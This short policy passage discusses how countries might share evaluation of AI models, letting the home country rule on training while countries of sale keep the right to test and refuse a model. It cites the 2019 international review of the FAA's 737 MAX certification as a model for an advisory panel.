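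The arrangement most likely to work is for the home country to rule on training, while each country where the model is sold keeps the right to test it and refuse it. Governments would have to promise not to withhold a model from evaluators in any country where the developer plans to sell it. A lenient home ruling would then be harder to hide, because foreign evaluators would later test many of the same models and could publish what the first evaluator had missed. However, this arrangement would not protect Europe from a dangerous model that an American evaluator had cleared for use only inside an American company.

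An example from aviation gives some hope for a joint panel that only advises. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, to review how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. They criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing and recommended changes, but had no say in when the plane could fly again. Governments might accept a similar advisory review of AI rulings well before they would accept a binding one.
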